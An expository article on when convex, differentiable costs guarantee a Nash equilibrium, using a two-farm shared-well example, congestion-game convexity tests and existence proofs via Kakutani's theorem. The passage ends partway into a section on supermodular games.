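# Convex and differentiable costs in games: when they guarantee an equilibrium, when it is unique, and where they fail under congestion

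## Agents whose costs depend on one another

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Each decision-maker is called an agent (or player), and the situation is called a game. A haulier choosing a route, an electricity retailer deciding how much power to buy for tomorrow evening and a household choosing when to charge its car are all agents whose costs depend on what others do. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad, 2026) lists electricity markets, electric vehicle charging, traffic networks and communication systems among the engineering uses of game-theoretic models.

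An ordinary optimisation problem has one quantity to minimise, whereas a game has one for each agent. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025), which applies the theory to neuroscience, points out that in general no set of actions minimises every agent's cost at once, so a game needs a different definition of a solution. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own action.

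Much of the applied literature also assumes that each agent's cost is convex and differentiable in that agent's own action.

### Two farms and a well

Two farms each need 6 units of water a day. They share a well, and each buys from the mains whatever it does not pump. Mains water costs 12 a unit however much anyone buys. Well water gets dearer as the level drops: when the farms together pump s units, every unit costs s. (Sorin and Wan (2015), in *Finite composite games*, set the same problem on two roads, with every quantity one twelfth as large.)

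Farm 1's action is the amount x_1 that it pumps, and its action set, the collection of actions open to it, is every number from 0 to 6. Its cost function gives what it pays for each combination of the two farms' actions:

J_1(x_1, x_2) = x_1 × (x_1 + x_2) + 12 × (6 − x_1)

Farm 2 has the same cost function with the roles swapped. With any number of agents, agent i's cost is J_i(x_i, x_-i), where x_i is its own action and x_-i is the actions of all the other agents. Each agent wants to minimize its own J_i.

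Suppose farm 2 pumps 4. Farm 1 then pays 57 if it pumps 3, 56 if it pumps 4, and 57 if it pumps 5. Pumping 4 is its best response, meaning an action that minimises its cost against given actions of the others. For a general x_2 the best response works out at 6 − x_2/2, so farm 1 pumps all 6 units if its neighbour leaves the well alone and only 3 if its neighbour pumps 6. Farm 2 reasons in the same way, and the two rules agree at exactly one point, where both farms pump 4. Each is then playing a best response to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, a profile x (one action for each agent) is a Nash equilibrium when

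J_i(x_i, x_-i) ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i) for every agent i and every action y_i in its action set.

If both farms pumped 3, each would pay 54 instead of 56. But if one pumps 3, the other's best response is 4.5, which lowers its own cost to 51.75 and raises the first farm's to 58.50. Both farms have this incentive, so the cheaper arrangement does not hold without an enforced agreement.

### Convex, continuous, differentiable

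A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points:

(1 − θ)x + θy lies in the set whenever x and y do, for every θ from 0 to 1.

Davenport and Romberg (2026), in their lecture notes on optimisation, describe a convex set as one in which someone can walk straight from any point to any other without leaving the set. The farm's action set, every number from 0 to 6, is convex. A set containing only 0 and 6 is not, because it leaves out the numbers between them, such as 3.

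A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord joining two of its points:

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) for every θ from 0 to 1.

Take farm 1's cost when farm 2 pumps 4. It is 60 at x_1 = 2 and 60 again at x_1 = 6, so the chord stands at 60 over the midpoint, x_1 = 4, where the cost itself is only 56. The function is strictly convex if the inequality is strict between any two different points:

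f(θx + (1 − θ)y) < θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) whenever x ≠ y and 0 < θ < 1.

A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, whereas other convex functions may have a flat bottom and so a whole interval of minimisers. Farm 1's total cost is strictly convex in x_1, although the part it pays for its mains supply, 12 × (6 − x_1), is linear and so convex but not strictly convex.

Continuity means the absence of jumps:

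f(x_k) approaches f(x) whenever x_k approaches x.

A tariff that adds a fixed charge the moment consumption passes a threshold breaks this condition. The derivative is the slope of the graph at a point:

f′(x) = the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h as h shrinks to 0.

For farm 1, facing a neighbour who pumps 4, the derivative of the cost is 2x_1 − 8. It is −2 at x_1 = 3 (pumping more would save money), 0 at 4, and 2 at 5. An action may also have several components, as when a farm draws on m different wells. The function then has one partial derivative for each component, taken while the other components stay put, and the list of them is the gradient:

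∇f(z) = (∂f/∂z_1, …, ∂f/∂z_m).

A function is continuously differentiable if its gradient exists everywhere and is continuous. A convex function need not be continuously differentiable. For example, the absolute value |x| is convex and continuous but has a kink at 0, where it has no derivative.

Convexity and differentiability work well together because of a fact about tangents, which the lecture notes *Review of Convex Optimization* give as a theorem: a convex differentiable function lies on or above every one of its tangent lines,

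f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) for all x and y.

If the slope at x is zero, the last term vanishes and no y does better than x, so a local check is enough to identify a global minimum. "Slope equal to zero" is the simplest first-order condition, meaning one that involves only first derivatives. At the edge of an action set, the condition becomes an inequality. If mains water cost 30 a unit instead of 12, farm 1's cost would still be falling at x_1 = 6, and the farm would pump 6 units, the most it can use.

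### Congestion and three kinds of user

The well is a simple case of congestion. In general, users share a resource, such as a road, a cable or an hour of the night on a power grid. User i takes an amount x_i, and the load s is the total use, x_1 + … + x_n. Each unit costs c(s), so user i's bill is x_i c(s). Wan, Jacquot and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players*, identify the particular feature of congestion games as a unit cost that depends only on the total demand, no matter whose use produced it. With several resources, a user's total bill is the sum of the bills for each. In their application, the resources are time periods over which owners of electric vehicles spread their charging. Wan and colleagues also subtract a private benefit from the bill, for instance one that shrinks as a user's schedule moves away from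 their preferred one.

Taking more can raise a user's bill through both the quantity and the unit price. When each farm pumps 4, the load is 8 and each farm pays 32 for well water. If farm 1 pumps 5 instead, the load becomes 9 and its bill rises by 13 to 45. The extra unit adds 9, and the higher price on the four units it was already pumping adds 4. Farm 2's bill also rises, from 32 to 36, but J_1 does not include this increase, so farm 1 has no reason to count it. A user's marginal cost is the rate at which its own bill grows for a very small increase in use, c(s) + x_i c′(s). When each farm pumps 4, this is 8 + 4 = 12, which equals the price of mains water, so the farm stops at 4.

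That calculation suits a small number of agents, like the two farms, who are each large enough to change the load and can divide their demand in any proportion. These are splitting users, known in the literature as "atomic splittable". *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) lists packet routing, traffic and logistics networks as applications. Each splitting user has a convex action set and, if the unit cost is well behaved, a smooth convex bill, so the tools of the previous few paragraphs apply directly.

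Now suppose the farms are replaced by many small ("nonatomic") users, households that together need the same 12 units but are each too small to affect the load. A household's own x_i is negligible, so the term x_i c′(s) drops out and the household compares only unit costs. At a load of 8, the well costs 8 a unit and the mains 12, so households keep switching to the well until it supplies all 12 units. Each household then pays 12 a unit, the same as it would without the well. Sorin and Wan observe that the inequality describing an equilibrium of small users follows directly from the definition, while for splitting users it comes from the first-order conditions of each agent's own minimisation.

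Finally, suppose that each farm has a single pipe and must take all 6 units from one source. Such "unsplittable" users can draw only 0 or 6 units from the well, so the slope of the cost between those points is irrelevant to their choice. A farm alone on the well pays 36. If both use the well, each pays 72, the same as for 6 units from the mains. So if one farm pumps, the other pays 72 either way. It can join the well, stay on the mains or toss a coin, and each of these gives an equilibrium. Because the options are finite, arguments for this case tend to rely on counting moves or on agents who randomise, choosing a probability where splitting users choose a quantity.

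At the same prices and total demand, the daily load on the well is thus 8 if users can split their demand, 12 if users are small, and 6 or 12 if users are indivisible and do not randomise. People can disagree about which description fits a real system. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) reports a continuing debate over whether small users are a suitable model even of road traffic, where it is unclear whether a vehicle's size can be ignored.

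### The standard assumption

Tatarenko and Nedić (2025), in *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games*, make the usual assumption that every action set is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary) and every cost function is "convex and continuously differentiable in x_i for each fixed x_-i". Liu and Huang (2024), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, use almost the same words and call the condition "standard". *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (2025) defines a "convex game" by convexity alone, without requiring differentiability.

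The condition must hold for each fixed x_-i. To check it, one fixes the others' actions, looks at J_i as a function of x_i alone, and repeats this for all possible values of the others' actions. Farm 1's cost expands to x_1² + (x_2 − 12)x_1 + 72, which is an upward-opening parabola in x_1 with the same curvature for every x_2. A change in x_2 affects only the linear term and so moves the lowest point.

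Economists usually have agents maximise a payoff, −J_i, instead of minimising a cost, J_i, so a convex cost becomes a concave payoff (a function is concave when its negative is convex). This is why such games are called "concave games", a name that goes back to a 1965 paper by J. B. Rosen. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) is a recent example, with payoffs that are jointly continuous in all players' strategies and concave in each player's own. The two conventions are equivalent, but many inequalities change direction between them.

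People make the assumption in order to settle three questions about a game.

- Does an equilibrium exist? Some games have none, at least when agents cannot randomise. Let two people each show heads or tails, and let one pay a penny if the coins differ and the other pay a penny if they match. Whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side.
- Is there only one? If there are several, the model no longer gives a definite forecast. Harks quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's complaint that it is not clear how players would arrive at one particular equilibrium out of the set of all of them. Own-action convexity is weaker here than one might hope. Tatarenko and colleagues note that it does not imply monotonicity, a further property of all the agents' derivatives taken together, on which they rely for uniqueness.
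- Can one find it from first-order conditions? For the farms this means solving 2x_1 + x_2 = 12 and x_1 + 2x_2 = 12 together, which gives 4 and 4 without any search through possible deviations. Tatarenko and Nedić build on the same idea for agents who can exchange information only with their neighbours in a network: each adjusts its action using the slope of its own cost, computed from its current estimate of what the others are doing.

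## What it means for a cost to be convex in one's own action

A game has own-action convexity when every agent's action set is convex and every agent's cost satisfies

J_i(θx_i + (1 − θ)y_i, x_-i) ≤ θJ_i(x_i, x_-i) + (1 − θ)J_i(y_i, x_-i)

for any two of its own actions x_i and y_i, every θ from 0 to 1, and every x_-i. Only agent i's action changes along the chord, so the inequality leaves open how J_i varies with the actions of the others.

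Papers differ in what they assume alongside convexity, beyond the standard closed action sets and continuous derivatives. *Continuous-time Discounted Mirror-Descent Dynamics in Monotone Concave Games* (Gao and Pavel, 2019) also requires payoffs to be continuous in all actions together. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) requires every action set to be bounded. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) allows an agent's available actions to depend on what the others do, as when two farms together may not pump more than a well holds.

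Second derivatives give a quicker check. A twice-differentiable function of one variable is convex on an interval exactly when its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, is never negative there. For several variables, Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* uses the Hessian, the square table of all second partial derivatives. It must be positive semidefinite, which means that the function does not curve downwards in any direction. Own-action convexity requires this only of the block of the Hessian for agent i's own action. For farm 1, that block is the single number 2.

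### Conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Joint convexity requires J_i to be convex in all the agents' actions at once, so the convexity inequality must hold even between two profiles in which every agent's action differs. The product x_1x_2 is convex in each agent's own action, because it is linear in either action when the other is fixed. But it is not jointly convex, because it equals 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1).

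The farms' costs contain this product. Farm 1 pays 72 if it pumps nothing while its neighbour pumps 6, and 52 if it pumps 2 while its neighbour pumps nothing. At the midpoint, where farm 1 pumps 1 and its neighbour pumps 3, farm 1 pays 64. This is more than the average of 62, so its cost is not jointly convex. That does not affect farm 1's decision, because farm 1 cannot change how much its neighbour pumps. Joint convexity implies own-action convexity, but a congestion bill x_i c(s) is never jointly convex where the unit cost is rising, because at x_i = 0 its Hessian in x_i and the others' use has determinant −c′(s)², which is negative.

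The total cost, J_1 + … + J_n, matters to a planner who controls everyone. For the two farms it is s² − 12s + 144, a convex function, although neither farm's cost is jointly convex. In general, neither property implies the other:

- If J_1 = J_2 = x_1x_2, each cost is linear in the agent's own action, but the total, 2x_1x_2, is not convex.
- If J_1 = −x_1² and J_2 = x_1² + x_2², the total is x_2², which is convex, but J_1 is concave in agent 1's own action.

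If the total cost is convex and each agent's cost is concave in the others' actions, then each agent's cost is convex in its own action. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022) defines "socially concave" games, which, in terms of costs, satisfy these conditions for some positively weighted total. Subtracting every other agent's weighted cost from this total leaves agent i's weighted cost. Each subtracted cost is concave in agent i's action x_i, so subtracting it adds a convex term, and a sum of convex terms is convex.

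The farm game belongs to the narrower class because each farm's cost is linear in its neighbour's pumping. If the well's unit cost were s² instead of s, farm 1's bill would be strictly convex in x_2 and the game would no longer qualify, although each farm's cost would still be convex in its own action. According to *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024), play converges in games of this class whenever every agent uses a learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the extra cost an agent has incurred compared with the best single action in hindsight.

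Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity. A function f is quasi-convex if the set {x : f(x) ≤ a} is convex for every level a. In one variable, this means that the function falls and then rises, or does only one of these. Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples include √|x|, which has its minimum at 0 and rises less steeply as x moves away from 0. The minimum points of a quasi-convex cost still form a convex set, but a slope of zero no longer guarantees a minimum (x³ is quasi-convex and has slope zero at 0), and a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. Since a user's total cost is a sum over resources, it may not be quasi-convex even if the cost of each resource is.

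Strict convexity is a stronger condition than convexity and leaves an agent at most one best response. Without it, an agent may have many. In the coin game, for example, someone whose opponent tosses a fair coin expects the same cost from every probability of showing heads. Strong convexity is stronger still, requiring J_i to remain convex after (μ/2)‖x_i‖² is subtracted, for some fixed μ > 0. For a twice-differentiable cost in a single variable, this means the second derivative is at least μ everywhere. Farm 1's cost is strongly convex with μ = 2, while x⁴ is strictly but not strongly convex because its second derivative is 0 at the origin.

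A game can have many equilibria even when each agent always has exactly one best response. Suppose two agents choose numbers from 0 to 1 and each has cost (x_1 − x_2)². Each agent's only best response is to match the other's number, so every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* can mislead on this point because it credits Rosen with showing that a strictly concave game has a unique equilibrium. Rosen's condition is "diagonal" strict concavity, which involves all the agents' derivatives together.

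### The test for a shared resource

Suppose that the other users put a load of y on a resource and user i adds x_i, so that s = x_i + y. The slope of the bill x_i c(s) is the marginal cost, c(s) + x_i c′(s). Differentiating once more with respect to x_i gives the second derivative:

2c′(s) + x_i c″(s)

One c′ arises because each new unit costs more than the last. The other arises because each new unit also raises the cost of the units the user already had, and the number of those units grows.

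A user's bill is convex in their own action x_i if its second derivative in x_i is nonnegative for every x_i and y. This holds if c is nondecreasing and s c(s), the combined bill of all the users, is convex, which means that its second derivative, 2c′(s) + s c″(s), is nonnegative at every load s.

- If c″(s) ≥ 0, both terms of 2c′(s) + x_i c″(s) are at least zero, and so is their sum.
- If c″(s) < 0, the term x_i c″(s) is negative or zero, and it is lowest when x_i is largest. But x_i cannot exceed s, so 2c′(s) + x_i c″(s) ≥ 2c′(s) + s c″(s) ≥ 0.

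Harks gives this argument and calls the pair of conditions the "natural convexity assumption" for splitting users. The assumption is also necessary if users may take any amounts. Setting x_i = 0 leaves 2c′(s), so c must not decrease, and setting y = 0 makes x_i equal to s, which gives the other condition.

Convexity of s c(s) is therefore not enough to make each user's cost convex in their own use. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) makes this point about a common assumption in the congestion literature. Suppose users share a fixed rent of 20 in proportion to use, so that c(s) = 20/s. Then s c(s) is the constant 20, which is convex. But when the others use y = 4 units, a user pays 0 for 0 units, about 8.57 for 3 units and 12 for 6 units. The cost of 3 units is above 6, the average of the costs of 0 and 6 units, so the user's cost is not convex. The unit cost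 falls with total use here, and the user's cost is concave in their own use.

With several resources, the test can be applied to each separately, because a sum of convex costs is convex. Economists use the corresponding condition for revenue, which is that it be concave. When firms sell the same good at a price P(s) that depends on total output s, a firm i that produces x_i has revenue x_i P(s). This is concave in the firm's own output if P is nonincreasing and the industry's revenue, s P(s), is concave. Von Mouche and Quartieri (2015), in *Cournot Equilibrium Uniqueness in Case of Concave Industry Revenue*, give a simple proof of a uniqueness result for such markets.

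Many network models assume more than the test needs. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, first assume that each link's cost is convex in the user's own flow. They then mainly consider link costs that depend on the user's own flow x_i and the total flow s, increase in both, and have a marginal cost that strictly increases in both. A special case is the cost x_i c(s), where the unit cost c is positive, strictly increasing and convex. One such unit cost is the delay 1/(C − s) on a link of capacity C, which grows without limit as the load approaches C. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, shows that x_i c(s) is strictly convex in x_i without using second derivatives. The marginal cost is c(s) + x_i c′(s), and as x_i grows, the first term strictly increases and the second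 never falls.

### Unit costs that pass and one that fails

| Unit cost c(s) | 2c′(s) + s c″(s) | Is the bill convex? |
|---|---|---|
| √s | 3/(4√s) | Yes |
| s⁴ | 20s³ | Yes |
| s/(1 + s) | 2/(1 + s)³ | Yes |
| s²/(1 + s²) | 2s(3 − s²)/(1 + s²)³ | Not once s exceeds √3 |

The square root is concave, so each addition to the load raises the price by less than the one before. The bill is convex all the same, because the user pays the higher price on a growing number of units. Wherever c′ is positive, the test amounts to requiring that s c″(s)/c′(s) be at least −2, and for the square root that ratio is −1/2. For a power s^p it is p − 1, so every positive power passes, however steep. (Steepness can cause trouble with uniqueness.)

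The per-unit cost s²/(1 + s²) rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off toward 1 as the load s grows. A user alone on the resource has total cost s³/(1 + s²). Its marginal cost is 1 at a load of 1, peaks at 1.125 at a load of √3 (about 1.73), and then falls to 1.08 at a load of 3 and about 1.04 at a load of 5. Because the marginal cost falls past the peak, the user's total cost is not convex in its own load.

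The failure comes from how fast the cost approaches its ceiling, not from levelling off itself. The cost s/(1 + s) has the same ceiling of 1 and passes, as does arctan(s), one of several bounded costs in Harks's earlier paper. The gap below the ceiling shrinks roughly like 1/s for s/(1 + s) but like 1/s² for s²/(1 + s²). In the faster case, the surcharge on the user's existing units eventually shrinks by more than the price rises.

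A cost that fails the definition can still be convex in a user's own consumption when the others use enough. With this cost, 2c′(s) + x_i c″(s) is negative only where the user's share of the load, x_i/s, exceeds 2(1 + s²)/(3s² − 1). That threshold is 1 at a load of √3 and falls towards two thirds as the load grows, so the cost is convex for any user whose entire demand is at most twice what the others are using. But the definition requires convexity for every x_-i, including when the others use nothing.

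### What the condition means in practice

The cost to a user of a shared resource is convex in its own action if each further unit it uses adds at least as much to its cost as the unit before. If farm 2 pumps 4 units from a well, the first six units that farm 1 pumps add 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 to farm 1's bill. With a volume discount, a later unit can add less than an earlier one.

Modellers assume convexity mainly because it makes the set of best responses convex. If two actions both achieve an agent's lowest cost m, then by convexity any weighted average of them costs at most m, and it cannot cost less because m is the minimum. So every action between two best responses is also a best response. In one dimension, an agent's best responses therefore form either a single point or an interval.

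Without convexity, a gap between best responses can appear in ordinary circumstances. Suppose a user splits 6 units between two identical resources with unit cost s²/(1 + s²), and nobody else uses either. An even split costs 5.40. The minimum is about 5.31, reached by putting about 1.08 units on one resource and 4.92 on the other, so the user has two best responses, one the reverse of the other. The user's cost on each resource is increasing and therefore quasi-convex, but the total has two separate minima. If a second user places 0.1 units on one of the resources, the first user's only best response is to put the larger part on that same resource, where the unit cost is already close to its upper limit of 1. If the second user moves those 0.1 units to the other resource, the first user's best response moves nearly 4 units there too.

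Jumps of this kind can leave a game without any equilibrium. *Moreau-Smoothed Best-Response Pathways in Stochastic Nonsmooth Games* (2026) notes that existence results typically rely on convex objectives and that an equilibrium may not exist without them. Researchers in that area have turned to a weaker solution, the quasi-Nash equilibrium, which only has to satisfy a form of first-order condition. A convex cost also makes best responses easier to compute, because finding one becomes a convex optimisation problem, for which reliable methods exist.

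### When it is only a convenience

An agent's best responses depend only on how it ranks its actions. Replacing the cost x² with its fourth root, √|x|, keeps the ranking, and therefore every best response, but the new cost is not convex. So convexity is not necessary for any property that depends only on best responses.

Some conditions weaker than convexity keep most of its benefits. *Online Monotone Games* repeats a 2002 theorem of Cavazzuti, Pappalardo and Passacantando showing that first-order conditions still identify a Nash equilibrium if each cost is pseudo-convex in the agent's own action. A cost is pseudo-convex if it slopes downward from any action toward every better one, so a flat point is always a minimum. Invexity is weaker still and requires only that every point with zero gradient be a global minimum. *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization* (2026) shows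 that under invexity, when two agents have exactly opposed interests, the best responses form a connected set, though not necessarily a convex one.

Oligopoly offers a route that does not use concave profits at all. *Network Cournot Competition* (2014) gives a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium among firms that choose quantities of the same good. It assumes only that the price does not rise with total output and that production costs are convex, so a firm's revenue may curve either way. The method relies on supermodularity, which here concerns how a firm's output choice interacts with its rivals' total, Y. Write the firm's profit in terms of the industry total s that it brings about:

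(s − Y)P(s) − K(s − Y),

where K is its production cost. The mixed second derivative in s and Y is −P′(s) + K″(s − Y), which is never negative under the two assumptions. When rivals produce more, the industry total that the firm prefers therefore does not fall, even if its own best output jumps.

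## Why convex costs guarantee an equilibrium

Own-action convexity, with two milder conditions, guarantees that a game has a Nash equilibrium. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, who all published on it in 1952. It covers any finite number of agents and has three premises for each agent i:

- The action set X_i is non-empty, convex and compact. In finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded.
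- The cost J_i is continuous in all the agents' actions together.
- For every fixed x_-i, the cost J_i is quasi-convex in x_i.

The equilibrium is pure, meaning no agent randomises. Every convex function is quasi-convex, so a cost that is convex in the agent's own action meets the third premise. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, state Debreu's version in terms of payoffs, which must be quasi-concave. Kim and Lee (2002), in *The Existence of Nash Equilibrium in n-Person Games with C-Concavity*, credit James Friedman with introducing quasi-concavity in 1977, but Debreu's conditions already included it.

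### The proof

Write B_i(x_-i) for the set of agent i's best responses to x_-i, and B(x) for the set of all profiles in which every agent plays a best response to x. A Nash equilibrium is a profile x that belongs to its own B(x). Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 gives conditions under which such a point must exist:

If S is a non-empty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and B assigns to each x in S a non-empty, convex subset B(x) of S, and B has a closed graph, then some x in S belongs to B(x).

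A closed graph means that limits of responses are still responses. If y(k) belongs to B(x(k)) for every k, and the sequences x(k) and y(k) converge to x and y, then y belongs to B(x). In a game, S is the set of all profiles, which is compact and convex because each action set is.

1. Best responses exist, because a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its minimum.
2. They form a convex set, as the minimum points of a quasi-convex function always do.
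3. Their graph is closed. Suppose b(k) is a best response to the others' actions z(k), and that b(k) converges to b and z(k) to z. Then J_i(b(k), z(k)) ≤ J_i(y, z(k)) for every action y. By continuity both sides converge, which gives J_i(b, z) ≤ J_i(y, z), so b is a best response to z.

Kakutani's theorem therefore applies, and the fixed point it guarantees is an equilibrium. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) had used the same argument, in barely a page, for agents who randomise over finitely many options. In a footnote, Nash thanks the mathematician David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem.

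The general proof of Kakutani's theorem takes some work, but on the interval from 0 to 1 it is short. All responses lie in the interval, so 0 has a response at or above 0, and 1 has a response at or below 1. Take the midpoint and any one of its responses. If that response is at or above the midpoint, keep the right half of the interval; otherwise keep the left half. The left end of the remaining interval still has a response at or above itself, and the right end has one at or below itself. Repeated halving closes in on a single point x. Because the graph is closed, x has a response p ≥ x and a response q ≤ x. Because the responses to x form a convex set, every point between q and p is also a response to x, so x is a response to itself.

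The last step fails if the set of responses to some x has a gap. Suppose the response is 3/4 to any x below 1/2, 1/4 to any x above 1/2, and either of these, but nothing else, to 1/2 itself. The graph is closed, but no x is a response to itself. If every point from 1/4 to 3/4 were a response to 1/2, then 1/2 would be a fixed point.

The theorem does not require differentiable costs. Suppose two agents each choose a number from 0 to 1, with costs J_1 = |x_1 − x_2| and J_2 = |x_1 + x_2 − 1|. Both costs are continuous and convex in the agent's own action, so the theorem applies. The only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), where both costs have a kink, so setting their derivatives to zero would not find it.

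### Adding up the costs

Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, took a different route, which Kim and Lee also follow. For two profiles x and y, let

Ψ(x, y) = J_1(y_1, x_-1) + … + J_n(y_n, x_-n).

Each term of Ψ(x, y) is the cost one agent would face if it alone moved from its action in x to its action in y. To find an equilibrium, it is enough to find a profile x for which y = x minimises Ψ(x, y) over all y, because changing only y_i changes only agent i's term. This method needs Ψ to be convex in y or to have some similar property, which a sum of merely quasi-convex costs may lack.

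The sum is also useful when agents share a limit on their actions, because y can then range over all the profiles that satisfy the limit. Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists under such limits too. Suppose the two farms together may pump at most 6 units a day. Farm 1 would like to pump 6 − x_2/2, but it can pump at most 6 − x_2, so it pumps that much. Farm 2 does the same, so every division of the 6 units is an equilibrium, including one that leaves a farm with nothing.

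Debreu had also allowed for such restrictions, provided that the set of permitted actions changes continuously as the others' actions change. Without that condition, step 3 can fail, because a better action may be permitted at the limit of a sequence of the others' actions while no action near it is permitted earlier in the sequence. Dasgupta and Maskin's example of such a restriction is a shopper's budget, which depends on wages and prices, which depend on what everyone else does. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used Debreu's theorem in 1954 to show that a competitive economy has prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

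### Games that break one premise

A game with convex costs can lack an equilibrium if the action sets are unbounded. Suppose two agents each choose any number from 0 upwards, with costs J_1 = (x_1 − x_2 − 1)² and J_2 = (x_2 − x_1 − 1)². Both costs are continuous and strictly convex in the agent's own action, and each agent always has a best response, which is to choose exactly one more than the other. An equilibrium would need both x_1 = x_2 + 1 and x_2 = x_1 + 1, which is impossible. If numbers above 100 are not available, both agents choosing 100 is an equilibrium.

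A game may have no equilibrium when each agent has only two actions. In the coin game, write 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The agent who pays a penny when the coins differ has cost J_1 = x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2, and the agent who pays when they match has cost J_2 = 1 − J_1. Whatever the two choose, one of them can lower its cost by switching. Each cost is linear in the agent's own action, so the equilibrium is missing only because the agents cannot choose numbers between 0 and 1. If they could, with the same formulas, (1/2, 1/2) would be an equilibrium, because when one agent plays 1/2, the other's cost does not depend on its own action.

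Reny's *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (2020) repeats a game that Maurice Sion published in 1958. Both agents choose a number from 0 to 1. Agent 2 pays agent 1 one unit if agent 1 plays 0 and x_2 is at most 1/2, or if agent 1 plays 1 and x_2 is above 1/2. Otherwise nobody pays. Each agent's cost is quasi-convex in their own action, but it can jump. Agent 1 can collect the unit against any given x_2, and agent 2 can avoid paying against any given x_1, so no pair of actions is an equilibrium.

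The game has no equilibrium because of the jump at one point, (0, 1/2). Agent 1 still collects there, but would collect nothing if x_2 were slightly higher. If agent 1 collected nothing at (0, 1/2) either, agent 2 could play 1/2 and never pay, and the game would have an equilibrium. Several of the game's other jumps do not prevent an equilibrium.

**A non-convex cost.** Let agent 1 chase agent 2 on the interval from 0 to 1:

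J_1 = (x_1 − x_2)² and J_2 = −(x_1 − x_2)².

The action sets are compact and convex, the costs are smooth, and J_1 is strictly convex in x_1. The only premise that fails is convexity of J_2 in x_2, because J_2 is concave in x_2. Agent 1's best response is to match agent 2's position, and agent 2 can then always lower its cost by moving away, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Agent 2's best response is the end of the interval farther from agent 1, which is 1 if x_1 is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. At x_1 = 1/2 both ends are best responses but no point between them is, so the set of best responses is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

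### What randomising restores

The chase does have an equilibrium if agents may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over an agent's actions, or a lottery for short. A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which agents may use such lotteries and compare them by expected cost. In the chase, agent 1 plays 1/2, and agent 2 plays 0 or 1 with equal chance. Agent 1's expected cost is then

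½x_1² + ½(1 − x_1)² = (x_1 − ½)² + ¼,

which is lowest at x_1 = 1/2. Against 1/2, agent 2 pays −1/4 at either end of the interval and more anywhere else, so it has no reason to change either.

Randomising makes both an agent's set of choices and its expected cost convex. An average of two lotteries is another lottery, so the set of lotteries is convex even if the actions have gaps between them. If an agent uses lottery p with probability θ and lottery q otherwise, its expected cost is θ times that of p plus (1 − θ) times that of q. Expected cost is therefore linear in the agent's own probabilities, and so convex, whatever the shape of the original cost.

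For finitely many actions, this gives Nash's theorem of 1950. The (1/2, 1/2) equilibrium of the coin game on the whole interval is an example, if each number is read as the probability of showing tails. With a continuum of actions, the set of lotteries is infinite-dimensional, so the original version of Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extended the theorem to such sets. The proof picks finitely many points that come close to every point of the set, applies Kakutani's theorem to the finite-dimensional shape they span, and takes a limit as the points approximate the set more closely. It follows that every game with compact action sets and continuous costs has a mixed equilibrium, without any convexity assumption.

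This more general result gives a weaker prediction. It specifies only how often agent 2 takes each action, not what it will do on a given day, and agent 2 never plays its average position, 1/2. Agent 2 also has no reason of its own to use equal chances, because every lottery over 0 and 1 has the same expected cost for it when x_1 = 1/2. If agent 2 plays 1 with probability p, agent 1's best response is x_1 = p, so any probability other than 1/2 would lead agent 1 to move. Agent 2's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on agent 1's cost. Expected cost is also an odd basis for a one-time decision, such as where to build a pumping station.

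These doubts do not arise when costs are convex, because an agent can then replace any lottery with its average action without increasing the expected cost. If the agent's cost is strictly convex, the average action has a strictly lower cost, which is why agent 1 does not randomise in the chase.

### Best responses that all move the same way

When non-convex costs make best responses jump, a game may still have a pure equilibrium if the jumps all go in a harmless direction.

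Donald Topkis, and later Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studied supermodular games, in which a rise in one agent's action makes a rise in another's more attractive. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, survey the theory. For smooth costs and actions that are single numbers in closed, bounded intervals, the condition is

∂²J_i/∂x_i∂x_j ≤ 0 for every pair of different agents i and j.

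If an action has several components, the mixed second derivatives between an agent's own components must also be at most zero. The condition does not restrict ∂²J_i/∂x_i², the curvature in an agent's own action.

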